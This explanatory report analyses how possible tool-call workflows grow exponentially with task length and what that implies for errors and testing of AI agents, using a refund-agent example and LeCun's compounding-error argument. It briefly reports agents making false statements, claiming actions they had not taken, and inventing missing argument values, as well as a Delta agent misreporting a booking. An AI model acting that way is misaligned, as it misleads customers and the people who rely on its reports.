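# How the number of possible tool-call workflows grows, and what it means for errors in long agent tasks

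## Tools, workflows and errors

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are functions that search a database, send a message, run code or move money. The model outputs the name of a function, the surrounding software runs it, and the model receives the result before calling another. Companies use agents for tasks such as customer support and programming.

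Because the model chooses its tool calls as it goes, it can complete the same task through many different sequences of calls, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. The number of possible sequences doesn't by itself determine the probability of error, because an agent that nearly always picks the right call will stay on a good path however many bad ones exist. Anyone who infers a risk of error from the number of sequences therefore has to show how the two are connected.

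### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop starts with a context, which is text containing the model's instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. The model replies with a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments, the values the function needs, such as an order number. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context and chooses its next call.

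Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, write the choice as a random draw. For one call at a time, and with the history written in, their formula becomes

(τₜ, αₜ) ~ π( · | u, D, hₜ)

where τₜ is the tool at step t, αₜ its arguments, u the user's request, D the set of tool descriptions, and hₜ the calls and results so far. The symbol π stands for the agent's policy: the probability it gives to each call it might make. So two runs on the same request can take different routes, and an odd result at step two changes the odds of everything after it. The loop ends when the model judges that it has dealt with the request, or when it reaches a step limit. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also lists errors among the common exit conditions.

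In a scripted program, by contrast, the programmer decides the order of calls before any customer writes in. The script may branch (for example, it may refuse a refund if the purchase is more than 30 days old), but the programmer wrote every branch, and someone reading the code could list them all. An agent's developer chooses which tools are available and leaves the order of calls to the model. OpenAI recommends agents for work that is hard to reduce to fixed rules, and gives refund approval in customer service as an example.

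In this report, a workflow is the ordered sequence of tool calls that an agent makes from the start of a task to its end. Other uses of the word differ. Anthropic uses it only for scripted systems, while OpenAI uses it for whatever steps meet the user's goal.

### A refund agent

An agent that handles refund requests for an online shop might have eight tools. Four look things up (`find_customer`, `find_order`, `read_policy` and `check_payment`), two send messages to the customer (`ask_customer` and `send_email`), and two change the shop's records (`issue_refund` and `close_ticket`). *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts actions into these three categories, reading, communicating and writing, because each needs a different audit. Auditors check whether lookups respect privacy and are authorized, whether messages are true, and whether changes to the records follow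 policy and can be undone.

A customer named Ana Reyes writes that her kettle arrived broken and that she wants her money back. Six calls settle the matter:

1. `find_customer`, with her email address, returns account 310.
2. `find_order`, with account 310, returns order 5521: one kettle, $38, delivered four days ago.
3. `read_policy`, with "damaged goods", returns the rule: a full refund within 30 days of delivery.
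4. `issue_refund`, with order 5521 and $38, returns a confirmation.
5. `send_email` tells her that the money is on its way.
6. `close_ticket` ends the case.

The example is small but realistic. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives its retail agent 15 tools, seven of which write to the database. When Cao and colleagues ran three newer models on the test's retail and airline tasks, runs averaged between 6.6 and 8.7 tool calls.

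A workflow's length, L, is the number of calls in it, and Ana's case has L = 6. The branching factor, b, is the number of different calls the agent could make at a given step. Here b is 8 if we count only tool names, and far larger if we also count arguments, since refunds on orders 5521 and 5522 are then different calls. A workflow is reachable if the tools, permissions and rules allow it. The shop's setup doesn't stop the agent from calling `issue_refund` before checking anything, so workflows that start this way are reachable, even if a competent model would almost never follow one.

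The step error rate, ε, is the probability that a given call is wrong. It describes the model's choices, while b describes the options available, and neither determines the other. A model might choose badly once in a thousand steps with eight options, or once in three with two. If ε were the same at every step and errors were independent, the chance of an error-free run would be (1 − ε)^L, but both assumptions may not hold. ε can also vary for the same model. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), watt-tool-70B made 97.5 percent of its calls correctly when it had a single Python tool and 65 percent with Java tools, so its ε was 0.025 in one setting and 0.35 in the other. A long task that mixes easy and hard calls has only an average ε, which can hide a high error rate at an important step.

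A call is "wrong" here if it is a bad choice given the case and what the agent knows so far. A call that differs from the example run isn't necessarily wrong, because Ana's six calls are only one of several correct workflows. For example, the agent could just as well read the policy before it looks up the order. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, warns developers against checking for an exact sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

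### How a call goes wrong

Suppose that at step 3 the agent calls `check_payment` instead of `read_policy`. It learns that Ana's card payment of $38 went through, but nothing about the policy on broken kettles. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) calls this kind of error functional confusion. The model understands the request but picks a function similar to the right one, such as sending a text message when the user asked for an email. The paper also lists two other kinds of wrong tool, those that do not exist and those unrelated to the request. An invented tool is usually the least dangerous of the three, since the harness has nothing to run.

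In a second faulty run, the agent searches by name instead of email address. The shop has two customers called Ana Reyes, and both bought a kettle. The agent takes the wrong record, passes the other woman's order number to `issue_refund`, and sends her $38. It picks the right tool every time but gets one argument wrong. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, cite a classification with separate entries for wrong argument names, wrong types and wrong values. The distinction matters because software can often reject a misspelled argument name, or a word where it expects a number, but the other Ana's order number is valid. Wrong values are also common. Along with wrong types, they are the errors that most models in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* consistently made. One cause is missing information. Albayaydh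 and colleagues report a study in which models tended to make up a plausible value when the user had left one out, although they could have asked. The refund agent can use `ask_customer` to request a missing value, but it has to choose to do so.

In the third faulty run, the agent calls the right tool with the right arguments, but too early. It finds Ana, finds order 5521, refunds $38, and only then reads the policy. *ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists eight errors that agents make with tools in conversation. One is premature invocation, a call made before the agent has all the information it needs from the user. A related error appears in *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning, where the most common failed calls were to tools whose inputs an earlier step had not yet produced. Such a call fails immediately, so the harness can report it. But the early refund succeeds, because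 `issue_refund` needs an order number and an amount, which the agent has, and only the shop's rules require it to read the policy first.

Unnecessary calls also count toward ε. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares whether a model called a tool with whether that model needed one. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls in 38.2 percent of cases. Most such calls do little besides waste time, so a high error rate can include many errors that do little harm.

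An error is harder to locate when the agent omits a call, because an omission has no step of its own. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), leaving out a required tool was the most common selection error, accounting for 61.7 percent of selection errors for OpenAI's o1-mini and 88.8 percent for ToolACE-8B. If the refund agent skips `issue_refund` and emails Ana that her money is coming, we can attribute the error to the email, which came too early. If it reads the policy and then stops, Ana gets no refund even though every call the agent made was correct.

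*CRITICTOOL* (2025) distinguishes the model's errors from environment errors, such as a connection that times out. A timeout in `find_order` is not a wrong call, but a model that repeats the same failing call until it hits the step limit is making wrong calls. Researchers who count every error message as the model's mistake will overstate ε. They will also miss the refund to the wrong Ana, which produces no error message.

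### A wrong call, a failed task and a lasting harm

People who say that an agent "made an error" may mean that its run contained a wrong call, that it failed the task, or that it did damage nobody could reverse. The runs above come apart on these three events:

| What the agent does | Wrong call? | Task fails? | Irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the payment by mistake, then reads the policy and finishes correctly | Yes | No | No |
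| Refunds Ana first, then reads a policy that allows it | Yes | No | No |
| Refunds the other Ana, who keeps the money | Yes | Yes, unless the right Ana also gets hers | Yes |
| Reads the policy and stops | No | Yes | No |

Wrong tool calls and failed tasks tend to occur together. *PruneTIR* (2026), a study of models that reason with tools, found that erroneous calls were more numerous, and made up a larger share of all calls, in runs that ended in a wrong answer than in runs that ended in a right one. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long, realistic tasks, more frequent tool-call errors were associated with lower success for most models. These are correlations, and a hard task could cause both the wrong calls and the failure, so they don't show how many failures removing the wrong calls would prevent.

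Either of the two events can also occur without the other because of how testers define success. Yao and colleagues compare the final state of the database with the state it should be in, and check that the agent's messages contain the required facts. Under this rule, extra lookups don't lower the score, and neither does issuing a return without the customer's confirmation, although the policy forbids it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their criteria may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. Grading can also mark a good result as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

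Cao and colleagues checked runs that *τ-bench* scores as successes based on the final state, looking for broken rules, false statements, ignored requests and claims about actions the agent had not taken. Between 27 and 78 percent of these runs, depending on the model and the domain, had at least one of these faults. They call such runs corrupt successes. On the retail tasks, counting corrupt successes as failures lowers GPT-5's success rate from 0.79 to 0.58 and Mistral-Large-3's from 0.68 to 0.16.

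Many of the violations behind those figures are in what the agent told the customer, so the figures are not rates of wrong tool calls. Among GPT-5's corrupt successes on the airline tasks, actions that broke policy made up 35.1 percent of the violations and false statements about policy 29.7 percent. GPT-5 was also the judge, including of its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and upheld about 94 to 95 percent of them, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

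Irreversible harm depends less on how often an agent errs than on which tool call it gets wrong. In August 2026, a Delta passenger asked the airline's AI agent to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (View from the Wing, 2026) reports that the agent told her the return was still booked, while Delta's system refunded the whole ticket. The blog report relies on the passenger's own post and the refund record she published. Delta's staff reportedly could not restore the ticket, and a new one-way ticket would have cost nearly twice as much. The blogger guesses that either the agent requested a full cancellation or Delta's software treated a narrower request as one. In the second case, the agent may have made the right tool call but told the passenger the wrong result.

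OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool by whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake, and to keep a human involved in large refunds and order cancellations. By that standard, most of the refund agent's tools are low-risk. A colleague can reopen a ticket, and the agent can repeat a lookup. The exceptions are `issue_refund` and `send_email`, because the money may not be recovered and an email to the wrong Ana discloses what another customer bought. A harder case might add ten lookups to the workflow and still contain only one refund and one email. The extra lookups raise L without adding irreversible steps, but they give the agent more chances to pick up the wrong customer number. That error does no damage until the agent passes the number to `issue_refund`.

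## How the number of possible workflows grows

Extra lookups also multiply the number of workflows that the agent could follow. At the first step, the refund agent can call any of its eight tools. Whichever one it calls, all eight are available again at the second step, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 sequences of two calls, then 512 of three. With b options at each of L steps, the number of workflows is

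b × b × … × b = b^L

With eight tools, there are 8^6 = 262,144 possible workflows of six calls, the length of Ana's case, and 8^12, or about 69 billion, of twelve calls. Because length is the exponent, doubling it squares the count, whereas doubling the number of tools to sixteen multiplies the six-call count by only 64. If the number of options varies from step to step, the count is the product of the options at each step, b₁ × b₂ × … × b_L.

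Since the agent can stop early, we may also want the total for all lengths up to L. Write the total as S = b + b² + … + b^L. Multiplying S by b raises each exponent by one, so in bS − S every term cancels except b^(L+1) and b, which leaves

S = (b^(L+1) − b) / (b − 1)

With eight tools and up to six calls, there are 299,592 possible workflows (S), and seven-eighths of them have exactly six calls.

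These totals include absurd workflows, such as closing the ticket six times in a row. Rules that forbid some calls would lower the count, but the shop has no such rules. If the refund, the email and the closing of the ticket must come last, in that order, only three of the 262,144 workflows settle Ana's case in six calls. Among the lookups, `find_customer` has to come before `find_order`, and `read_policy` can go before, between or after them. Deployed agents don't pick tools at random, but one that did would hit one of the three workflows about once in 87,000 attempts.

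### Which calls count as different

The count so far includes only tool names, not their arguments. If each tool has ten plausible argument values (such as ten order numbers or ten sections of the policy), the agent has 80 options at each step, and the number of possible six-call workflows rises to 80^6, about 2.6 × 10^11. That is a million times the count for tool names alone, because each of the six steps multiplies the count by ten.

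Real tools differ in how many settings they have, and b is then the sum of the settings over all tools. `close_ticket` may have only one. `send_email` takes free text, and even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^150 possible 50-word emails, most of them gibberish. Many of the sensible ones differ in ways that would not matter to Ana, so the count depends on which differences we decide to include. A different order number matters for any purpose, but a different phrasing of the same apology matters only if emails are compared as exact strings.

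When one tool can do almost anything, counting only tool names instead underestimates the number of workflows. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, including commands that read files, delete them or start other programs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models a shell as their only tool and 50 bugs to fix in open-source software. If we count by tool name, b is 1 and there is exactly one workflow of each length. But the models' averages ranged from 10.5 to 81.8 steps per run, and the agent could type any command at each step.

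Whether tool names are enough to distinguish an agent's decisions therefore depends on how narrow the tools are. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently agents act when they repeat a task, and used the result to predict whether they would succeed. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, between 41 and 60 percent of steps were the command "go to", with the destination given in the argument. Ignoring arguments made the predictions for GPT-5.4-mini clearly worse there. In AppWorld, where the models called between 173 and 227 different functions, ignoring arguments made the predictions very slightly better, since function names already separated most decisions.

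### Sequences and alternatives

A scripted workflow has far fewer routes than b^L, and two rules are enough to count them. When one part follows another, their counts multiply, because any route through the first can precede any route through the second. When the process takes exactly one of several alternatives, their counts add. Crampton and Gutin (2018) state both rules for business processes in *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability*.

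Suppose the shop replaces its agent with a script. The script identifies the customer by email address or by order number, which makes two routes. It then refunds, refuses or replaces the item, and a replacement can be the same model or a different one, so this part has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 routes. Finally, it sends an email, which is one route. Routes add across alternatives and multiply across successive steps, so the whole script has 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 routes. The formula b^L follows from the same two rules, because an agent's workflow is L choices in sequence, each among b alternatives.

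Crampton and Gutin also calculate the maximum number of routes through a script with k written steps. A series of choices among three steps each gives the most, 3^(k/3) routes when k is a multiple of three. Groups of three are best because k steps divided into groups of i alternatives give i^(k/i) routes, and among whole numbers i^(1/i) is largest at i = 3. A script with 18 written steps can therefore have at most 3^6 = 729 routes, each six steps long. The refund agent has 262,144 possible workflows of that length with only eight tools, because it can use any tool again at every step, while each step in the script has a fixed place.

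The 729 routes differ in which steps they contain. Crampton and Gutin don't count different orders of the same steps, so for two parallel branches they multiply the number of routes through each. Order does matter in an agent's workflows, which raises the count. Two parallel branches of three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, since the first branch can occupy any three of the six positions. In *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024) score a model's plan by comparing it with valid orders of a reference plan. They use at most 20 orders because checking all of them would take too long.

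Workflows that people build by hand are mostly short and sparse. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 10,803 public templates for n8n, a platform that runs steps users connect in a diagram. The median template had 17 steps and 12 connections, and its longest path had 8 steps. Seventeen percent were purely sequential, and 49 percent contained exactly one branch or merge.

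Wu and colleagues also report a median average node degree of 1.4. Node degree counts the connections both into and out of a step, so it is not a branching factor. A template with 17 steps and 12 connections has 24 connection ends, or about 1.4 per step. An unbroken chain of 17 steps would average 1.9, so a typical template has steps or fragments that aren't connected to the main path. A run through an eight-step path with a single two-way branch can take two routes, while an agent choosing among eight tools at each of eight steps has 8^8, or about 17 million, possible workflows.

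The comparison makes the templates look somewhat more constrained than they are. About a quarter of them contain a loop, and a loop without a limit allows infinitely many routes. Half include a step that can send a request to any web service, and 54 percent include one that runs custom code, so the step names don't show everything the templates can do. A third contain an AI agent as a step, which may bring back the open-ended choice within that step. Templates that people publish for others to copy may also be tidier than the ones companies run.

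### From reachable to likely

The count b^L gives the same weight to a workflow that the agent follows every day and to one it would never follow. To take account of the agent's habits, we can use entropy, a measure of how uncertain a choice is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the effective branching factor is 2^H. Eight equally likely tools have an entropy of 3 bits and an effective branching factor of 8. A choice with a certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and an effective branching factor of 1.

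Suppose that at each step the refund agent gives its first choice a probability of 97 percent and splits the other 3 percent equally among the remaining seven tools. The uncertainty about whether it makes its first choice is 0.19 bits, and the uncertainty about which other tool it might pick adds 0.03 × log₂ 7, or 0.08 bits. The total is about 0.28 bits per step, equivalent to a choice among 2^0.28, or about 1.21, equally likely tools. The entropies of successive steps add up, so six calls have 1.67 bits, equivalent to about 3 equally likely workflows.

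| Calls | Workflows by tool name | With ten settings per tool | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 2.6 × 10^11 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 6.9 × 10^22 | 10 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10^45 | 1.4 × 10^95 | 16,000 |

The effective number also grows exponentially, but from a much smaller base, and it hardly depends on how many unlikely options there are. With 100 tools instead of eight, and still 97 percent probability on the first choice, the effective branching factor would be 1.31. Six calls would then be equivalent to about 5 workflows, compared with a raw count of a trillion. Only measurement can show whether an agent with 100 tools would still put 97 percent on its first choice.

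All 262,144 workflows can still occur when the effective number is 3, but 43 of them account for almost 99 percent of runs. The agent makes its most likely choice at all six steps in 0.97^6, or 83 percent, of runs. In another 15 percent, it makes a different choice at exactly one step, which can happen in 6 × 7 = 42 ways.

The calculation makes several assumptions. The 97 percent is invented and stays the same at every step, whereas a real agent may be nearly certain to choose one tool at one step and much less predictable at the next. A single step at which the agent is evenly split between two tools adds one bit of entropy, which doubles the effective number of workflows. We can add the entropies only if we measure each one given the calls before it. The table's last column also leaves out arguments and holds the request fixed. The agent's workflows would vary much more over a day of different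 customers, and they should, because the customers want different things.

A low effective branching factor shows that an agent is predictable, but someone has to check separately whether its usual choice is correct, because entropy measures only variety. If the agent issued the refund before reading the policy in 97 percent of runs, its effective branching factor at that step would still be 1.21.

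### How much agents vary from run to run

Researchers estimate this variety by giving an agent the same task several times. Ma and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared the agent's choices whenever it was in the same situation, even if it had taken a different number of steps to get there. They measured the proportion of pairs of runs in which the agent made the same choice. On average, this proportion equals the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ pᵢ², and its reciprocal is another version of the effective branching factor. For the 97 percent agent, this version gives 1.06 instead of 1.21 because squaring gives rare choices less weight.

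In one example, Qwen3.8-27B had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. It looked around first in five runs and went straight to a countertop in the other five. Pairs of runs therefore agreed on this choice 44 percent of the time, which corresponds to about two options. All ten runs later reached the same second countertop and took the same actions from there on. The ten runs contained 60 actions but passed through only 11 distinct situations. Most of the variety was in the search for the saltshaker, and it did no harm here because all ten runs succeeded.

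Mehta tested whether varied tool-call sequences are associated with wrong answers. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using one tool to search for documents, one to read them and one to submit the answer. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test whose answers require facts from more than one document. Submitting ends the run, so in a five-call run each of the first four calls is either a search or a read. That gives 2^4 = 16 possible sequences of tool names, and far more if sequences with different search terms are counted separately. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 distinct sequences, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Questions on which a model took longer also tended to produce more distinct sequences. This is consistent with longer runs having more possible sequences, although uncertainty could cause both.

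The models answered 82 to 87 percent of runs correctly on questions where they used one or two sequences, and 41 to 65 percent on questions where they used four or more. Mehta warns that much of this gap comes from question difficulty, because a hard question makes a model more likely both to vary its sequences and to fail. Among the easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. On hard questions, consistent models often repeated a mistake. Of the 61 cases in which a model answered a hard question consistently, the scoring marked 52 wrong, though about 30 percent of those 52 were correct answers in different wording.

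A smaller experiment by Mehta comes closer to testing whether variety causes errors. On 20 questions with five runs each, Mehta lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0. The average number of distinct sequences fell from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude, from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini and from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama, but none of the three became more accurate. GPT-4o, an older model that Mehta tested separately, gained nine percentage points in accuracy. Twenty questions are too few to rule out small effects, but following fewer workflows did not by itself make most of these models more accurate.

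*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is the closer comparison for the refund agent, because the refund agent's tools have typed arguments and side effects. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, with ten simulated tools. Ten tools allow 1,000 sequences of three calls, but the models averaged only 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences per task. The order of tools varied less between runs than the arguments did. The average similarity between two runs of the same task was 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments, where 1 means identical.

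Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 may come from the different formulas used for the two scores. When two runs differ in one of two calls, the sequence score is 0.5, but when they differ in one of two arguments, the argument score is 0.33, because Yagubyan divides the one shared value by the three distinct values in the two runs. Vague requests also lowered the argument score, which was 0.52 on tasks that Yagubyan deliberately left underspecified, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 on the others.

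Yagubyan found that 90.2 percent of runs were correct where the order of tools was stable, and 61.2 percent where it was not. Stable arguments did not predict correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That conclusion would be risky for the refund agent, because most of the variation in the simulated tasks was in things like capital letters, date formats and message wording, while a change in the order number can send $38 to the wrong Ana. The result for tool order also partly follows from the scoring, since a run that omits a required tool automatically fails and its tool order differs from that of runs that include the tool.

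Running a task repeatedly won't reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time. Ma and colleagues' measure was least useful on WebShop, a simulated online store where almost every run searches, clicks on a product, chooses options and buys. They attribute this to unsuccessful runs following the same steps as successful ones, so an agent can consistently buy the wrong product.

### What the count limits: testing

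The number of possible workflows matters most to anyone who wants to test them all before customers use the agent. Eight tools allow 64 ordered pairs of calls, such as `find_order` followed by `issue_refund`. A six-call workflow contains five adjacent pairs, so 13 well-chosen workflows could in principle cover all 64. Covering all 512 ordered triples would take at least 128 workflows, and covering every six-call sequence would take all 262,144 workflows.

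At this length, the main obstacle to testing every workflow is that the tester can't choose which one the agent follows. For the 97 percent agent, a particular workflow with one departure from the usual choices turns up about once in 270 runs, and one with two departures about once in 61,000. A tester could call the tools directly in any order, but that would test the tools and the harness without testing the model's choices. Money is a smaller obstacle. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, reports 7,605 test runs at a total cost of $227, or about three cents each. At that price, 262,144 runs would cost about $7,800, although testing every twelve-call workflow would cost $2 billion.

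Testers of ordinary software have long-established measures of coverage, such as the proportion of lines of code that their tests execute. For agents, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted equivalent, and report that developers decide case by case when they have tested enough. Bhardwaj proposes five measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Tool coverage is the proportion of available tools that the agent called at least once during testing.
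- Path coverage is the number of distinct workflows observed, divided by an estimate of how many there are.
- State coverage rises with the number of distinct situations the agent has been in, with diminishing returns.
- Boundary coverage is the proportion of extreme argument values tried, such as a refund of zero or of the largest amount allowed.
- Model coverage is the proportion of the intended language models that the tests included.

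Path coverage needs a denominator, and b^L would make every result practically zero. Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If d distinct workflows have turned up, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Many workflows seen only once suggest that many more remain unseen. In 100 runs, the 97 percent agent would typically follow about 15 distinct workflows, 12 of them once and 2 of them twice. The estimate is then 15 + 144 / 4 = 51, and path coverage is 15 / 51, or 29 percent. This estimate is close to the 43 workflows that account for nearly all of the agent's runs, and far below the 262,144 possible workflows. So a tester who reaches high path coverage has seen most of the workflows the agent tends to follow, but may have seen almost none of the others it could follow. Coverage can also fall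 as testing continues. If the next run turned up a sixteenth workflow, the estimate would rise to 58 and coverage would drop to 27 percent.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They found that in recent work, testers focus less on covering all possible actions and look instead for evidence that they have exercised the intended structure, the rules on tool access and the restrictions under realistic conditions. According to Richard and colleagues, sorting workflows into groups and testing one from each is risky when similar actions have different consequences. In their example, a planning system proposes to reassign two military units. One is a maintenance unit, and the other is protecting the main force an hour before it moves. A tester who treats both proposals as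 "reassign a unit" and checks only the first will miss the dangerous one.

We can put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate without testing every possible workflow. If the agent fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. After n error-free runs, we can reject any p for which that chance is below 5 percent, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the runs satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. A hundred error-free runs therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the agent fails in less than about 3 percent of cases. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, the shop would need 3,000 runs without a failure.

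Agents that sometimes fail also need many test runs. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent passes 90 percent of its test runs, and the developer wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its true pass rate is at least 85 percent. A hundred runs are not enough, but 200 are.

The bound 3/n does not depend on b or L. A hundred error-free runs support the same bound whether the agent has 64 reachable workflows or 69 billion, because the bound is on how often the agent fails on the cases it gets, whichever workflows it takes. It holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones, the tester notices every failure, and the agent stays the same. It gives little protection against a customer who deliberately words a request to push the agent onto a rare workflow, since the test cases did not include such requests. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories from earlier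 runs can start to behave differently even though nobody has updated its software. The shop may then be relying on 3,000 successful runs by what is in effect a different agent.

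## The case that long workflows almost always contain an error

A hundred error-free runs of six calls are weak evidence that runs of fifty calls will be error-free too. If the shop starts giving its agent longer cases, it needs to predict how the risk of a wrong call grows with length. One pessimistic prediction is that a long enough workflow almost certainly contains an error, however small the step error rate.

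### The product rule

Suppose that each call is wrong with the same probability ε, whatever happened at earlier calls. The first call is right in a proportion 1 − ε of runs. The second is right in the same proportion of those, so (1 − ε)² of all runs are still free of errors after two calls, and (1 − ε)^L after L calls. Every other run contains at least one wrong call, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − ε)^L

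| Calls | Risk at ε = 0.1% | Risk at ε = 1% | Risk at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.4% |

At an error rate of 1 percent, the risk of at least one error passes one half at the 69th call. For small ε, that point comes after about 0.69/ε calls, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If "almost always" means 95 percent of runs, it takes about 3/ε calls, or 300 at an error rate of 1 percent. watt-tool-70B, which had an ε of 0.35 with Java tools, would reach 95 percent after only seven calls to such tools.

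A developer can also use the formula to find how accurate each call must be. To have a chance R of an error-free run, each call must be right with probability R^(1/L). For R = 90 percent, each call must be 98.3 percent accurate over six calls, about 99 percent over ten and 99.9 percent over a hundred. A workflow ten times as long needs an error rate about ten times lower. An accuracy that sounds good for a single call can be poor for a whole workflow. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) gives the example of ten steps at 90 percent each, which all succeed only 35 percent of the time.

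The formula is older than language models. Reliability engineers call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on missiles. If a system needs every component to work, and the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. A machine with 1,000 such parts, each 99.9 percent reliable, works 37 percent of the time.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind applying this formula to language models: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. The third assumption is needed only to predict that a run will fail, since a run can contain a wrong call and still succeed.

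The argument also doesn't depend much on a constant error rate. If the rate varies between steps, the chance of an error-free run is the product of the terms 1 − εₜ, where εₜ is the error rate at step t. This product is never higher than it would be if every step had the average rate. For example, ten calls with an error rate of 5 percent each are all correct 60 percent of the time. If nine of them are always right and the tenth is wrong half the time, the average rate is still 5 percent, but only 50 percent of runs are error-free. The result therefore depends most on the assumption that errors are independent.

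### LeCun's argument

The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He criticizes the way language models write. They are autoregressive, which means they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls autoregressive language models "doomed". He defines e as the probability that a token takes the model "outside of the set of correct answers". If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), he describes an error as leaving the tree of correct answers. He accepts that training can make e smaller, but argues that it can't eliminate the problem. The solution, he writes,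 would be a model that is fluent without being autoregressive.

In the tree, each possible token is a branch, and each complete answer is a path from the root to a tip. If there are b possible tokens at every step, and g of them keep the answer correct, then there are b^n possible answers of n tokens, of which g^n are correct. The correct share is (g/b)^n, which shrinks exponentially with length when g is less than b, even if the number of correct answers grows.

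LeCun has kept to the argument. In his slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University, he still included the formula, with the condition "assuming independence of errors", and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He left Meta that November, and Quartz describes his next project as a bet that large language models are a dead end. He has also acknowledged the argument's weak point, calling independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

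To apply the argument to an agent, we convert tokens into calls. If a call takes 50 tokens and each token has a 0.1 percent chance of spoiling the call, ε is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9 percent. A six-call workflow then contains an error 26 percent of the time. But LeCun's e is narrower than ε, because a token counts toward e only if no correct answer remains possible after it, whereas ε also includes wrong calls that the agent can recover from, such as an unnecessary payment check.

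*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's chance of a fully correct run falls as the task gets longer, because each decision is a random draw that sometimes comes out wrong. In the paper's example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarize each and write a report. A three-line loop in an ordinary program would visit every page exactly once, but an agent that decides what to fetch next might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A better model lowers the error rate at each step, but the chance of an error still grows with the number of steps. Retries don't guarantee success either, since the decision to retry is another random draw.

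Qi and colleagues are right that if errors are independent and ε stays above zero, the chance of an error-free run approaches zero as L grows. But real workflows have a finite length, and for any given length, a low enough ε makes the risk as small as we like. At an error rate of one in 100,000, only 0.1 percent of hundred-call runs contain an error. A company therefore can't judge from the limit alone whether its workflows are too long, because the answer depends on its L and ε.

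### Why a shrinking share of correct workflows doesn't imply failure

Another version of the argument uses only the size of the tree. *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI?*, a listener's summary of one of his talks, says that the model is almost always wrong because it chooses among exponentially many options, only one of which is correct. This version doesn't need an error rate, but it depends on an unstated assumption.

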